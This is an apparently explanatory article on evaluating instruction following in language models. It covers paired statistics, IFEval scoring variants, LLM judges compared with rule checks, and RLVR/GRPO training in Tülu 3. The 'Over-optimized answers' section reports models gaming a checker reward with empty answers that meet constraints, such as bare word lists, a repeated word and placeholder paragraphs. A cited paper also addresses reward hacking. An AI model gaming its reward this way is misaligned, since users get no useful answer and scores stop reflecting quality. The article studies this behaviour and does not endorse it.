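Two models usually answer the same prompts, and many of those prompts are easy for both or hard for both. Comparing only the two totals ignores this. A paired comparison looks at each prompt in turn, so prompts on which the models get the same verdict cancel out and add nothing to the uncertainty. In Miller's notation, the variance of the difference is

Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*),

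where the last term grows as the models agree more about which prompts are hard.

Suppose model A passes 444 of the 541 prompts and model B passes 428, a difference of 3.0 points. If the two scores were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 2.4 points and could easily be due to chance. But the prompt-by-prompt results show that both models passed 416 prompts and both failed 85, while A alone passed 28 and B alone passed 12. The uncertainty comes from those last 40 prompts, and the standard error falls to 1.2 points. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from 0.7 to 5.2 points, so A is probably better.

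The gain is often smaller than in this example. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared a very large number of model pairs on many benchmarks and found, as a rule of thumb, that the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single model's score. The last row of the table above uses this rule. Averaging several answers per prompt reduces the error further. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 problems, Wang puts the smallest detectable difference at 11 points for unpaired scores, 8 for paired scores, and 2 to 4 for paired scores with averaging.

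Published differences on IFEval are often small enough for this to matter. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that a new training method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 2.22 points at the prompt level and 0.96 at the instruction level, a net gain of 12 prompts and eight constraints, with one run per method. A gain of 12 prompts is significant at the 5% level only if the two models got different verdicts on at most about 37 of the 541 prompts. Two versions of the same model could differ that little, but the totals don't show whether these two did.

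### One benchmark, several scores

The choice of score can matter more than any of these errors. In *ChatGLM* (2024), a report on a family of Chinese models, the lowest and highest of GPT-4's four scores are 8.4 points apart, about five times the standard error.

Papers differ in which score they report. Dong and colleagues use prompt-level strict accuracy, as does the main text of *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025), "for simplicity". Others average all four scores, including *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) and *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025). *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) calls the average the standard protocol, although a number of teams don't use it. For GPT-4, the average is more than four points above the prompt-level strict score. The average is also harder to interpret because it isn't a proportion. Readers can't convert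 it into a number of prompts passed, and the simple formula for the standard error doesn't apply.

Score labels can also be wrong. *MedGUIDE* (2025), which introduced a medical benchmark, calls its IFEval score "instruction-level loose accuracy" but describes a rule that passes a response only if it meets every constraint, which is prompt-level accuracy. In the Tülu 3 report, Lambert and colleagues label the 82.4% as prompt-level loose in the overview of results but as strict in the table of final results after reinforcement learning. The evaluation description specifies prompt-level loose, so "strict" is almost certainly a slip. Anyone who compared the number in the second table with another model's strict score would give Tülu 3 an unfair advantage. For GPT-4, the loose prompt-level score is 2.4 points higher than the strict one.

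Even correctly labelled scores may not be comparable for reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before answering. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes a widely available evaluation setup that runs the checkers on the reasoning as well as the answer. A comma in the reasoning then breaks a ban on commas, even if the answer has none. For their own comparison, the researchers removed the reasoning before scoring. Their method got 78.2, and an earlier method, EvoLM, got 77.6. They warn that neither number is comparable with the score EvoLM's developers had published, because that score was calculated with the reasoning included.

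## How rule-checked scores compare with judged scores

The idea that rule checks lie between exact match and judging is based on how the three methods work. Published results can show whether the scores also behave that way, both during one model's training and across finished models.

### Tülu 3 after each training stage

Lambert and colleagues published scores for Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, each after SFT, after DPO and in its final form, which also went through RLVR. The AlpacaEval scores below are length-controlled win rates, and the IFEval scores are prompt-level loose accuracy.

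| | 8B after SFT | 8B after DPO | 8B final | Gain from DPO at 70B | Gain from DPO at 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (judged) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | +23.3 | +19.4 |
| IFEval (rule-checked) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | +0.5 | +2.6 |
| MMLU (exact match) | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 | +4.4 | +2.2 |

For the 8B model, DPO added 21.1 points on AlpacaEval, 8.3 on IFEval and 2.8 on MMLU, as one would expect if IFEval were a middle ground between the other two tests. The final stage changed each score by at most 1.3 points.

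The pattern is weaker at the larger sizes. AlpacaEval rose by about 20 points every time, but at 70B the IFEval gain was only 0.5 points, or about three prompts, and MMLU rose more. The 70B model had less room to improve, since it already scored 82.1% after SFT. Its preference data also lacked the 19,890 pairs aimed at constraints that the 8B model's data included. To make these pairs, Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o relax one constraint in a prompt, then used an answer to the relaxed prompt as the rejected answer to the original. Adding the pairs clearly raised IFEval scores in their experiments with the 8B model. So IFEval's place in the middle at 8B probably owes a good deal to the developers' choice of training data.

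Their supervised fine-tuning experiments also suggest that the two scores depend on different data and don't measure a single ability to follow instructions. When they left out WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the AlpacaEval score fell from 12.4 to 7.5, while the IFEval score fell only from 72.8 to 70.1. When they left out their synthetic data for constraints, mathematics and coding, the IFEval score dropped to 53.6 and the AlpacaEval score rose slightly, to 13.5.

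Point gains on these benchmarks are roughly comparable at best. One point on IFEval equals 5.4 prompts. An AlpacaEval score depends on the opponent, so the same improvement in a model's answers would produce a different gain against a weaker baseline than GPT-4 Turbo. On MMLU, a model can score about 25% by guessing among the four options.

The choice of scale can change which benchmark improved most. DPO eliminated 31% of the 8B model's IFEval failures, which fell from 27.2% of prompts to 18.9%. It closed only 24% of the gap between the AlpacaEval win rate and 100%, so IFEval improved more by this measure. AlpacaEval is again well ahead when improvement is measured by odds, which rose by a factor of 3.6 for AlpacaEval, 1.6 for IFEval and 1.1 for MMLU. MMLU improved least on all of these scales.

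### Why DPO favours the judged score

The simplest explanation for the large AlpacaEval gains is that an LLM judge chose the training pairs. For each prompt, Lambert and colleagues collected four answers from different models. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one, and a random lower-rated answer became the rejected one. DPO made the model more likely to write the kind of answer that GPT-4o rates highly, and AlpacaEval uses a closely related model as its judge.

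Training on one judge's preferences can also raise a model's score from a different judge. Lambert and colleagues had five models label the same 10,000 prompts and trained a model on each set of labels. The model trained on labels from GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of AlpacaEval's judge, scored 20.6 on AlpacaEval. The one trained on labels from Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, scored 21.5. Judges from different developers apparently have similar preferences, so avoiding the test judge during training does little to keep the test independent.

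Part of that shared taste may be a preference for longer answers, but length is unlikely to explain most of the gain here. The win rate corrects for length, and Lambert and colleagues used a version of DPO that divides each answer's log-probability by its length, which is meant to reduce the pull towards long answers. Other possible explanations are tone, organization, completeness and better content. DPO also improved some scores that don't depend on a judge's taste. The 8B model rose from 31.5 to 42.0 on MATH, a set of competition problems with reference answers, and from 76.2 to 84.3 on GSM8K.

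In earlier experiments, Feuer and colleagues took three 8-billion-parameter models that had been through SFT and trained each with DPO on UltraFeedback, a general set of preference pairs that doesn't target constraints. The judged score is from Arena-Hard, and the other two scores are averages over benchmarks with reference answers or rules.

| SFT data | Change in Arena-Hard | Change in instruction following | Change in world knowledge |
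|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-SFT-Mix | +8.1 | +0.7 | −1.0 |
| Magpie | +22.8 | +1.9 | −1.8 |
| UltraChat | +4.6 | −2.0 | −1.8 |

The instruction-following scores have margins of error of about 3.5 points, so none of those changes is distinguishable from zero. The judged score rose every time, even though the models lost some knowledge. This fits the 70B Tülu result better than the 8B one. General preference training reliably raises judged scores, but rule-checked scores rise with them mainly when the training data includes constraints.

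### Style and substance in 2024

Feuer and colleagues also tried to find out what the judges were rewarding. They changed Arena-Hard's judging prompt so that the judge scored completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness separately, as well as giving an overall verdict. Across the tested models, and averaged over four judges that included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the style score correlated with the overall score at 0.999, compared with 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness.

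The 0.999 correlation is less damning than it looks, because the same judge produced both scores and may give an answer it favors high marks for everything. Good models also tend to write well and get facts right, so the correlation can't separate the two.

In a second experiment, the researchers altered all of their top-scoring model's answers, one way at a time, and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. The score fell by 8% when the answers were bland and repetitive, by 13% when each contained a wrong fact, by 63% when they were compressed, and by 96% when they were sarcastic.

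This is better evidence, though the two changes were not equally large. The wrong version changed one important fact per answer, while the sarcastic version was obnoxious throughout, and many people would reject it too. GPT-4o-mini was also a weak judge, even in 2024. Still, a score that drops only 13% when every answer contains an error is hard to defend as a measure of quality.

IFEval would do no better on that test, because its checkers measure neither tone nor factual accuracy. Shortening the answers would affect its scores mainly where a prompt sets a minimum length.

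### Judges that contradict themselves

Newer judges are stronger, and recent work has focused on whether their verdicts are consistent. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested 13 judges on 650 questions with six answers each. Each judge compared all 15 pairs of answers to a question twice, with the order reversed the second time. The researchers counted a pair as inconsistent if the judge's preference changed, including from a win to a tie.

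The six answers came from models of very different ability in the easy half of the test and from Gemini 2.5 Flash alone in the hard half. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was inconsistent on 7.2% of the easy pairs and 25.0% of the hard ones, and GPT-5-Chat on 14.3% and 43.6%. (The paper's abstract gives a rate of nearly a quarter for both judges in difficult cases, which doesn't match the paper's results for GPT-5-Chat.) Inconsistency was among the highest on questions that called for precise instruction following. On the hard pairs in that category, the rates were 29.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 57.1% for GPT-5-Chat, compared with 19.3% and 28.7% in mathematics. Judges therefore seem least reliable on questions similar to those a program could often check.

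People weren't consistent either. On a sample of 50 questions, 20 graduate-level annotators contradicted one another on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. The comparison with the models isn't quite fair, because different people saw the two orders, while each model saw both. But the disagreement suggests that many of the hard pairs had no clear winner. Some of the inconsistency also seems to come from judges changing their criteria from one pair to the next. When a judge first wrote a set of criteria for each question and then used it for all the pairs, inconsistency fell by 16.1%.

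*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested whether unstable verdicts change a leaderboard by fixing the answers of ten models and running each judge ten times at temperature zero. The study used four judges and three benchmarks, MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The flip rate is the chance that two runs disagree about the same comparison.

| Judge | Flip rate on Arena-Hard | Flip rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
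|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Not completed |

Most of this noise disappeared in the totals. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the sets of top three and top five models stayed the same across all ten runs on both benchmarks. Sonnet 4.5 was less consistent as a judge, and the set of top three models on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of all pairs of runs. The model in first place never changed under any judge.

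Ayyagari then tested how many of the nine neighbouring pairs on the ten-model leaderboard the data could separate. With one Gemini run per prompt, six pairs on Arena-Hard and four on AlpacaEval could not be separated at 95% confidence. Removing the judge's randomness from the calculation left both counts unchanged. The main limit was the number of prompts, and IFEval has the same limit. A checker's repeatability makes individual verdicts easier to audit, but it improves the precision of a ranking much less than one might expect.

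Switching judges changed the results more than rerunning the same judge did. On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 disagreed on the order of about 13 of the 45 pairs of models. Only Gemini ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B, possibly because it favored its own answers. But a 2,048-token limit had cut off some of the longer answers, and the judges may have treated those differently. On AlpacaEval, no two judges disagreed on more than about three pairs. The average MT-Bench score ranged from 7.64 to 9.58 depending on the judge, so scores from studies that used different judges can't be compared.

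### IFEval and Chatbot Arena

Judged benchmarks are supposed to predict what people prefer, so a natural standard for both methods is Chatbot Arena, a public website where users ask a question, compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) compared several benchmarks with the Arena's April 2025 ranking of 23 models, using the version that adjusts for style, such as length and formatting. It measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. It also averaged each model's rank on a benchmark with its rank on IFEval, to see whether the combination matched the Arena ranking more closely.

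| Benchmark | Correlation alone | Combined with loose IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, loose | 0.919 | – |
| IFEval, strict | 0.880 | 0.911 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.905 | 0.946 |
| Arena-Hard prompts, GPT-4o as judge | 0.911 | 0.958 |
| AlpacaEval, raw | 0.761 | 0.891 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.746 | 0.925 |
| MixEval | 0.816 | 0.900 |

IFEval checks details such as commas and word counts, yet its model rankings matched those of Arena voters more closely than AlpacaEval's did. This is surprising because AlpacaEval's prompts represent what users ask and its judge evaluates the whole answer. IFEval's loose score also matched the voters' rankings better than its strict score, perhaps because voters don't mind an opening line such as "Sure, here it is".

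With only 23 models, small differences in the table mean little. The rough 95% intervals are 0.82 to 0.97 for loose IFEval and 0.51 to 0.89 for raw AlpacaEval. IFEval's lead over Arena-Hard could easily be chance, while its lead over AlpacaEval is more likely to be real. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the Arena itself is an imperfect standard, because its data collection is opaque and its voters may be biased.

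IFEval alone has a correlation of 0.919, compared with 0.761 for AlpacaEval alone and 0.891 for the two combined. Combining IFEval with the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval gives almost no improvement over IFEval alone. Only the combinations with Arena-Hard's prompts have clearly higher correlations than either part, which suggests that IFEval and Arena-Hard miss different things.

### General capability as a rival explanation

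IFEval rankings may match Arena rankings because strong models are better at most tasks. The 405, 70 and 8 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1 ranked 22nd, 56th and 103rd in the Arena and scored 89.3, 87.9 and 79.6 on IFEval. Almost any reasonable test would put these three models in the same order.

General capability explains part of the match between IFEval and the Arena, but apparently not all of it. MixEval gives a rough measure of capability. It matches real user queries with similar questions from existing benchmarks and grades the answers against references, so it mostly measures knowledge and reasoning. In the scores that Liu and colleagues list for the 23 models, the correlation between IFEval and the Arena is 0.90. The partial correlation, which removes what each shares with MixEval, is 0.71. A better measure of capability would probably lower the partial correlation further.

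Much of the agreement also comes from the models' wide range of ability. The correlation between IFEval and the Arena is only 0.35 among the 11 models ranked highest in the Arena, compared with 0.83 among the other 12. Llama 3.3 70B had the best IFEval score, 92.2, but was tied for 37th in the Arena. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 87.2 on IFEval and was 18th in the Arena.

Judged benchmarks have the same problem. Among the same 11 models, the correlation with the Arena is 0.51 for Arena-Hard and 0.39 for raw AlpacaEval. With so few models, none of these figures is reliably above zero. This may also explain why Feuer and colleagues, who looked at eight top models in 2024, found a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.51 between Arena-Hard and two large benchmarks with reference answers. Each of these tests can distinguish a strong model from a weak one but isn't much help in choosing between two good ones.

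### When developers train for the test

All these correlations describe models as their developers happened to train them. They don't guarantee that raising a model's IFEval score will raise its standing with users, and Tülu 3 is a direct counterexample.

After DPO, the 8B model scored 81.1 on IFEval and 33.5 on AlpacaEval. It would rank 15th of 24 on IFEval and 18th on length-controlled AlpacaEval if added to the list of 23 models, so the two tests roughly agree. Pyatkin and colleagues then trained this model with constraint checkers as the reward. Its IFEval score rose to 92.2, which would tie it with Llama 3.3 70B for first place, while its AlpacaEval score fell to 21.3, which would put it 23rd. Its MMLU score also fell, from 68.7 to 66.4, so the model had not become more capable overall. These rankings combine results from two research groups, but the groups' IFEval scores for the unmodified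 Llama 3.1 8B and 70B differ by no more than a point.

Judged scores can mislead in the same way as rule-checked scores, because training a model for either one produces text that suits the scoring method. In Feuer and colleagues' experiments, the judge ranked an 8-billion-parameter model above GPT-4, and the researchers attributed this to its long, didactic and blandly polite answers.

The case for IFEval as a middle ground is therefore strongest when comparing models that nobody trained on its constraint types. For these models, it gives repeatable scores, costs almost nothing to run, and produces about the same rankings as people do across a wide range of ability. Scores remain repeatable after a model is trained on the checks, because words are still counted the same way, but they may no longer track what users prefer. Since most developers now train on constraints to some extent, a model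 that ranks much higher on IFEval than on a judged benchmark, or much lower, deserves a closer look.

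## What verifiable rewards added to IFEval scores in Tulu 3

The most direct way to train a model on constraints is to use the checkers' results as the reward, as Lambert and colleagues did in November 2024 in the RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) stage of Tülu 3. This stage accounts for little of the family's high IFEval scores. It added 1.3 points and 0.6 points for the two smaller models, which trained on constraints. The largest model's reward stage used no constraint data, although OpenRouter, which sells access to many models, credits RLVR with improving that model's IFEval performance in its listing, *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 405B*.

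### The objective

Let *x* be a prompt and *y* an answer, and let π be the model in training. A frozen copy of the starting model, π_ref, serves as the reference. For Tülu 3, this was the model after DPO. Training tries to maximize

E[*v*(*x*, *y*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average E is over answers that π itself writes. The function *v* is the program's verdict expressed as a number, and Lambert and colleagues set it to 10 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

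The second term is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. For each answer, the KL divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability and the starting model's. It then averages these logarithms over the trained model's answers. If the trained model is 148 times as likely as the starting model to write an answer, the logarithm is about 5. The penalty for that answer is then 0.5 points of reward with β = 0.1 and 0.05 points with β = 0.01.

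Only the ratio of the reward to β affects which model is best under this objective. A reward of 10 with β = 0.1 is equivalent to a reward of 1 with β = 0.01, so values of β from projects with different reward scales aren't directly comparable. Some later work drops the penalty. For example, *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the same objective and then sets β to zero.

The objective also has an exact solution, in which the best model gives each answer a probability proportional to

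π_ref(*y* | *x*) · exp(*v*(*x*, *y*) / β).

With a reward of 10 and β = 0.1, the odds of passing rise by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, so this ideal model would practically always pass. It would write the passing answers that the starting model might have written, in the same proportions as before. If the starting model passes a prompt 5% of the time, the KL divergence is −ln 0.05, or about 3, so the penalty is 0.3, while the expected reward rises by 9.5. Even a fairly high penalty therefore leaves a net gain from obeying the constraint, but it discourages obeying in ways that the starting model would hardly ever have chosen.

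### PPO in outline

No training run reaches this ideal, because the algorithm has to discover passing answers by trial and error. Lambert and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the model in small steps:

1. The model writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The checker gives it 10 or 0. An answer that doesn't end properly, for instance because it ran into the length limit, gets a penalty of 10 points.
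3. The algorithm splits up the KL penalty and subtracts a share at each token, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes.
4. A second network, the value model, estimates from each unfinished answer how much reward to expect. The difference between what happened and what the value model expected is called the advantage.
5. The algorithm makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

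The "proximal" part of the name refers to a limit on the last step. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its old one, and *A* its advantage. *Text Before Vision* (2026), a paper about training models to interpret remote-sensing images, writes out the quantity that PPO maximizes for verifiable rewards, which is the average of

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*).

The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and Lambert and colleagues set ε to 0.2. If a token starts with a probability of 10% and has a positive advantage, raising its probability above 12% brings no further gain. This limits how much one lucky answer can change the model.

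Suppose the model passes a certain kind of prompt 81% of the time and the value model has learned this. The value model then predicts a reward of 8.1, so a passing answer has an advantage of only 1.9 and a failing one has −8.1. If the model always passes, every advantage is zero (ignoring the penalty), and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

The value model started as a copy of a reward model trained on preferences. So a learned model of answer quality still influenced training, though it supplied none of the reward.

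### The training prompts

Lambert and colleagues combined three tasks in one set of 29,946 prompts.

| Task | Prompts | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 7,473 | Whether the final number matches the stored answer |
| MATH, competition problems | 7,500 | Whether the final answer matches the stored answer |
| Instructions with constraints | 14,973 | Whether the answer meets the constraint |

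The model earns a reward for matching a stored answer on half of the set and for passing a rule check on the other half. For the second half, the researchers sampled ordinary instructions from the training data of Tülu 2, the previous model family, and combined them with constraints from IFEval's taxonomy. The constraint comes before the instruction in some prompts and after it in others.

The model therefore practised the same constraint types that IFEval tests, but on different requests. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that a model can overfit in this setup, so they measured the target scores at several points during training. They also trained on each task alone, starting from both SFT and DPO models, and report that the gains carried over to the test in every configuration, which for IFEval means new prompts with familiar constraint types. To test unfamiliar types, the team built a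 separate benchmark, IFEval-OOD.

### IFEval before and after the reward stage

The table shows prompt-level loose accuracy after each stage.

| | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 72.8 | 82.1 | 82.4 |
| After DPO | 81.1 | 82.6 | 85.0 |
| After the reward stage | 82.4 | 83.2 | 86.0 |
| Gain from the reward stage | +1.3 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| Gain in prompts, out of 541 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Constraints in the reward data | Yes | Yes | No |

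In the 8B model, most of the gain after SFT came from DPO. In the 70B model, neither of the later stages added much to the SFT score.

A gain of seven prompts may be due to chance. It would be significant at the 5% level only if the models before and after the reward stage got different verdicts on about ten or fewer of the 541 prompts. The number could be that small, since the second model is a lightly modified version of the first, but the totals don't show how many verdicts changed. The gain of three prompts at 70B is even weaker evidence of improvement.

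The 405B model gained a full point in a reward stage that used only MATH problems, more than the 70B model gained with nearly 15,000 constraint prompts in the mix. Practice at mathematics may have made the 405B model a little more careful in general, or it may have passed five more prompts by chance. In either case, a rise of about a point after the reward stage is poor evidence that rewarding constraints caused it.

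Lambert and colleagues dropped the constraint data at 405B because it had helped little in early runs. *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025), Ai2's announcement of the model, reports that MATH data alone gave better results than a combination of GSM8K and IFEval data, whereas smaller models benefited from more varied data. It suggests that this may be because larger models are better suited to complex tasks that need specialized data. A simpler possibility is that the larger model had less left to learn from the easier prompts.

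The finding that constraint data didn't help at this size probably rests on little experimentation. In each round of training, generating the answers took about 550 seconds, training on them about 1,500 and copying the new weights about 25. If those steps ran one after another, a round took around 35 minutes on 256 GPUs. Ai2 limited the tuning of settings because of the computing required, used a value model of only 8 billion parameters, and released the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from a run that it had meant to continue.

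### Why the gain was small

One reason is that the developers chose checkpoints for overall performance, not for the highest IFEval score. Some of the 8B runs reached 84.8 on IFEval but did worse on other tests. Those runs beat the DPO model by 3.7 points, or about 20 prompts, while the released model beat it by 1.3 points. IFEval was one of 12 scores in the overall average, so the extra 2.4 points over the released model would have raised the average by only 0.2, and a loss of 2.4 points on any other test would have cancelled this out.

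The same run also trained the model on mathematics. The published settings for the 8B model list 100,000 sampled answers, or a little over three per prompt, and about half of those would have been for constraint prompts. One pass in the later IF-RLVR experiments by Pyatkin and colleagues typically involved at least 960,000 sampled answers. Updates for the two tasks also changed the same weights, and an update that improves performance on one task may not help another, or may slightly harm it.

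A high KL penalty also limited the model's gains, because updates based on a few sampled answers are noisy. They change the model's tone, length and word choice as well as how well it follows instructions, and the penalty discourages all of these changes. A higher coefficient therefore keeps every score closer to where it began, including scores the developers wanted to raise. The objective alone doesn't impose this limit, since its exact solution shows that a model can in principle pass nearly every prompt with only a small KL divergence. Lambert and colleagues tried four coefficients between 0.01 and 0.1, and used relatively high ones for the released models.

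Finally, the model had already trained on these constraint types twice. For SFT, the researchers gave a language model a short description of an imaginary person, one or more constraints from IFEval's list, and a handwritten example, and asked it to write an instruction this person might give. A second prompt produced an answer meant to satisfy every constraint. These roughly 30,000 examples were part of the synthetic data, and without that data the 8B model had scored only 53.6 after SFT. At 8B, the preference pairs with a relaxed constraint then covered the same types again during DPO. When training with the checkers' rewards began, the model was already passing about four prompts in five, and it learned little from most of its passing answers.

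A strong start limits how fast a model learns, but at 81.1% the 8B model still had plenty of room to improve. Pyatkin and colleagues later trained the same DPO model on constraints alone and reached 92.2. So the choice of checkpoint, the short shared run and the penalty probably mattered more for the 8B model than a lack of room to improve. It is harder to tell for the 70B model, because no comparable run on constraints alone shows how high it could have scored.

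### Over-optimized answers

An appendix to the Tülu 3 report shows what happened when the penalty was low. It calls these the "higher KL" runs because a lower coefficient β lets the model move further from its start, which produces a higher KL. The examples compare a model trained with β = 0.01 to one trained with β = 0.1. Each of the five prompts makes the same odd request, to measure the length of a pen in centimetres, and adds one constraint.

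| Constraint | Answer with β = 0.01 | Answer with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Include "timberlike" and "unconnectedly" | The two words and nothing else | An estimate of 15 to 20 cm, then clumsy remarks that work in both words |
| Use "craspedodromous" 25 times | The word 25 times | A refusal to repeat the word so often, then an explanation of how to measure a pen |
| Avoid three rare words | "30" | A typical length of 14 to 15.5 cm |
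| Use the letter "e" 14 times | The letter 14 times, separated by commas | A length of about 15 cm and a statement that "e" appears 14 times |
| Write five paragraphs with dividers | "Paragraph 1" to "Paragraph 5", with dividers | The same |

Every answer in the middle column meets its constraint, but none is useful. Even "30", the only one that responds to the question, is about twice the length of a normal pen. Lambert and colleagues describe this as over-optimization against the reward function. The model was rewarded for meeting the constraint, whether or not it answered the question about the pen correctly.

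With the higher penalty, the answers are mostly sensible but follow the instructions less closely. The refusal almost certainly fails the check for 25 repetitions. The answer about the letter "e" contains the letter 15 times, counting the sentence that gives the total as 14, so it fails if the checker requires the exact number. The low-penalty model would score higher on these five prompts, although the high-penalty model gives a more useful answer about the length of a pen.

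The difference is consistent with how the objective is calculated. The starting model would almost never write a bare list of two rare words. Suppose the logarithm of the probability ratio for such an answer is 60. With β = 0.1, the penalty takes away 6 of the 10 points, so a normal sentence containing both words scores much higher. With β = 0.01, the penalty takes away only 0.6 points, so the list scores almost as well as a real answer and is much easier to get right.

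These five selected examples are all built on one strange request, and they don't show how common such answers were. The released 8B model apparently wasn't heavily over-optimized, since its win rate on AlpacaEval rose by a point during the reward stage. But the last example casts doubt on the idea that a higher penalty solves the problem, because both models wrote the same five empty paragraphs, and the appendix lists the second version among the answers that are not over-optimized. The starting model may already have tended to answer this prompt with placeholders, in which case the penalty for them would have been close to zero at any value of β.

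## Why training directly on the checks raises IFEval scores so much

In July 2025 Pyatkin and colleagues took the 8B Tülu 3 model after DPO and trained it with constraint checkers as the only reward. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, which is about 60 more prompts passed out of 541 and 59% fewer failures. Tülu 3's own reward stage had started from the same model and also used checkers, but gained 1.3 points. The larger gain is far too big to be sampling error, though response quality fell.

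### The recipe

Pyatkin and colleagues built each training prompt from a randomly chosen instruction in Tülu 3's SFT data and one or more constraints. The constraints came from IFEval's 25 types and 29 new types written for training, such as starting every sentence with a given word or putting every word in square brackets. They used a list of conflicts to keep contradictory constraints out of the same prompt. They also filled the blanks in the constraint templates with a wider range of values than IFEval does.

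Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* reports that the released data set has 95,373, each with one to five constraints. It also reports rerunning the training on five model configurations, including the same Tülu 3 model. All five got better at meeting the constraints in IFBench, which tests constraint types absent from the training data, so the improvement was not a fluke of a single run.

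The reward for an answer to a prompt with *n* constraints is

*R* = Σ *vᵢ* · *mᵢ* · *wᵢ*, summed over *i* = 1, …, *n*,

where *vᵢ* is the checker's verdict on constraint *i*, and *mᵢ* and *wᵢ* are a multiplier and a weight that let the developers make some constraints count for more. If every verdict is 1 or 0 and all the multipliers and weights are 1, the reward is simply the number of constraints that the answer meets.

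For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers of up to 2,048 tokens, sampled at a temperature of 1 so that they would differ. A run of 2,000 steps took about a day on eight GPUs.

### One GRPO step

The training algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper alternative to PPO. GRPO drops PPO's value model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the estimate of how much reward to expect. The advantage of answer *i* is

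*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Every token in the answer gets this same advantage. The rest works much as in PPO, including the clipping that limits each change.

Suppose the prompt is the one about sleep with the constraint "at least 400 words", and 4 of the 16 posts are long enough. The rewards are four ones and twelve zeros, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A passing post gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and a failing post gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the four long posts more probable and the twelve short ones less probable. Each long post has three times the weight of each short one, so the 16 advantages sum to zero.

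If all 16 posts pass or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) works out how the size of the update depends on the split between passing and failing answers. Each answer has a direction in which moving the model's weights makes that answer more probable. If *k* of the *G* answers pass, the GRPO update is the average direction of the passing answers minus the average direction of the failing ones, multiplied by √(*k*(*G* − *k*)) / *G*. This multiplier is the standard deviation in the advantage formula.

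| Answers that pass, out of 16 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure | Multiplier of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | 0.24 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0 | – | 0 |

If only one of 16 answers passes, it gets a very large advantage. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that this happens even when the answer passed by accident. The overall update is largest when half the answers pass.

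Very hard and very easy prompts waste most of the computation used on them. If the model passes a prompt with probability *p*, all *G* answers get the same verdict with probability *p*ᴳ + (1 − *p*)ᴳ. With 16 answers, that is 44% for a prompt with a 5% or 95% pass rate, and 85% at 1% or 99%. Larger groups make identical verdicts less likely but take more computation. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt with a 5% pass rate needs 69 answers to give 95% of the signal that a very large group would give, while a prompt with a 50% pass rate needs only 11.

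### Why several constraints and partial credit help

If a model meets each of a prompt's five constraints half the time, independently of the others, it meets all five in only 3% of its answers. With an all-or-nothing reward, 60% of groups of 16 answers would contain no pass, and the model would learn nothing from them. With the summed reward, the answers in a group almost always differ in how many constraints they meet, so practically every group produces an update.

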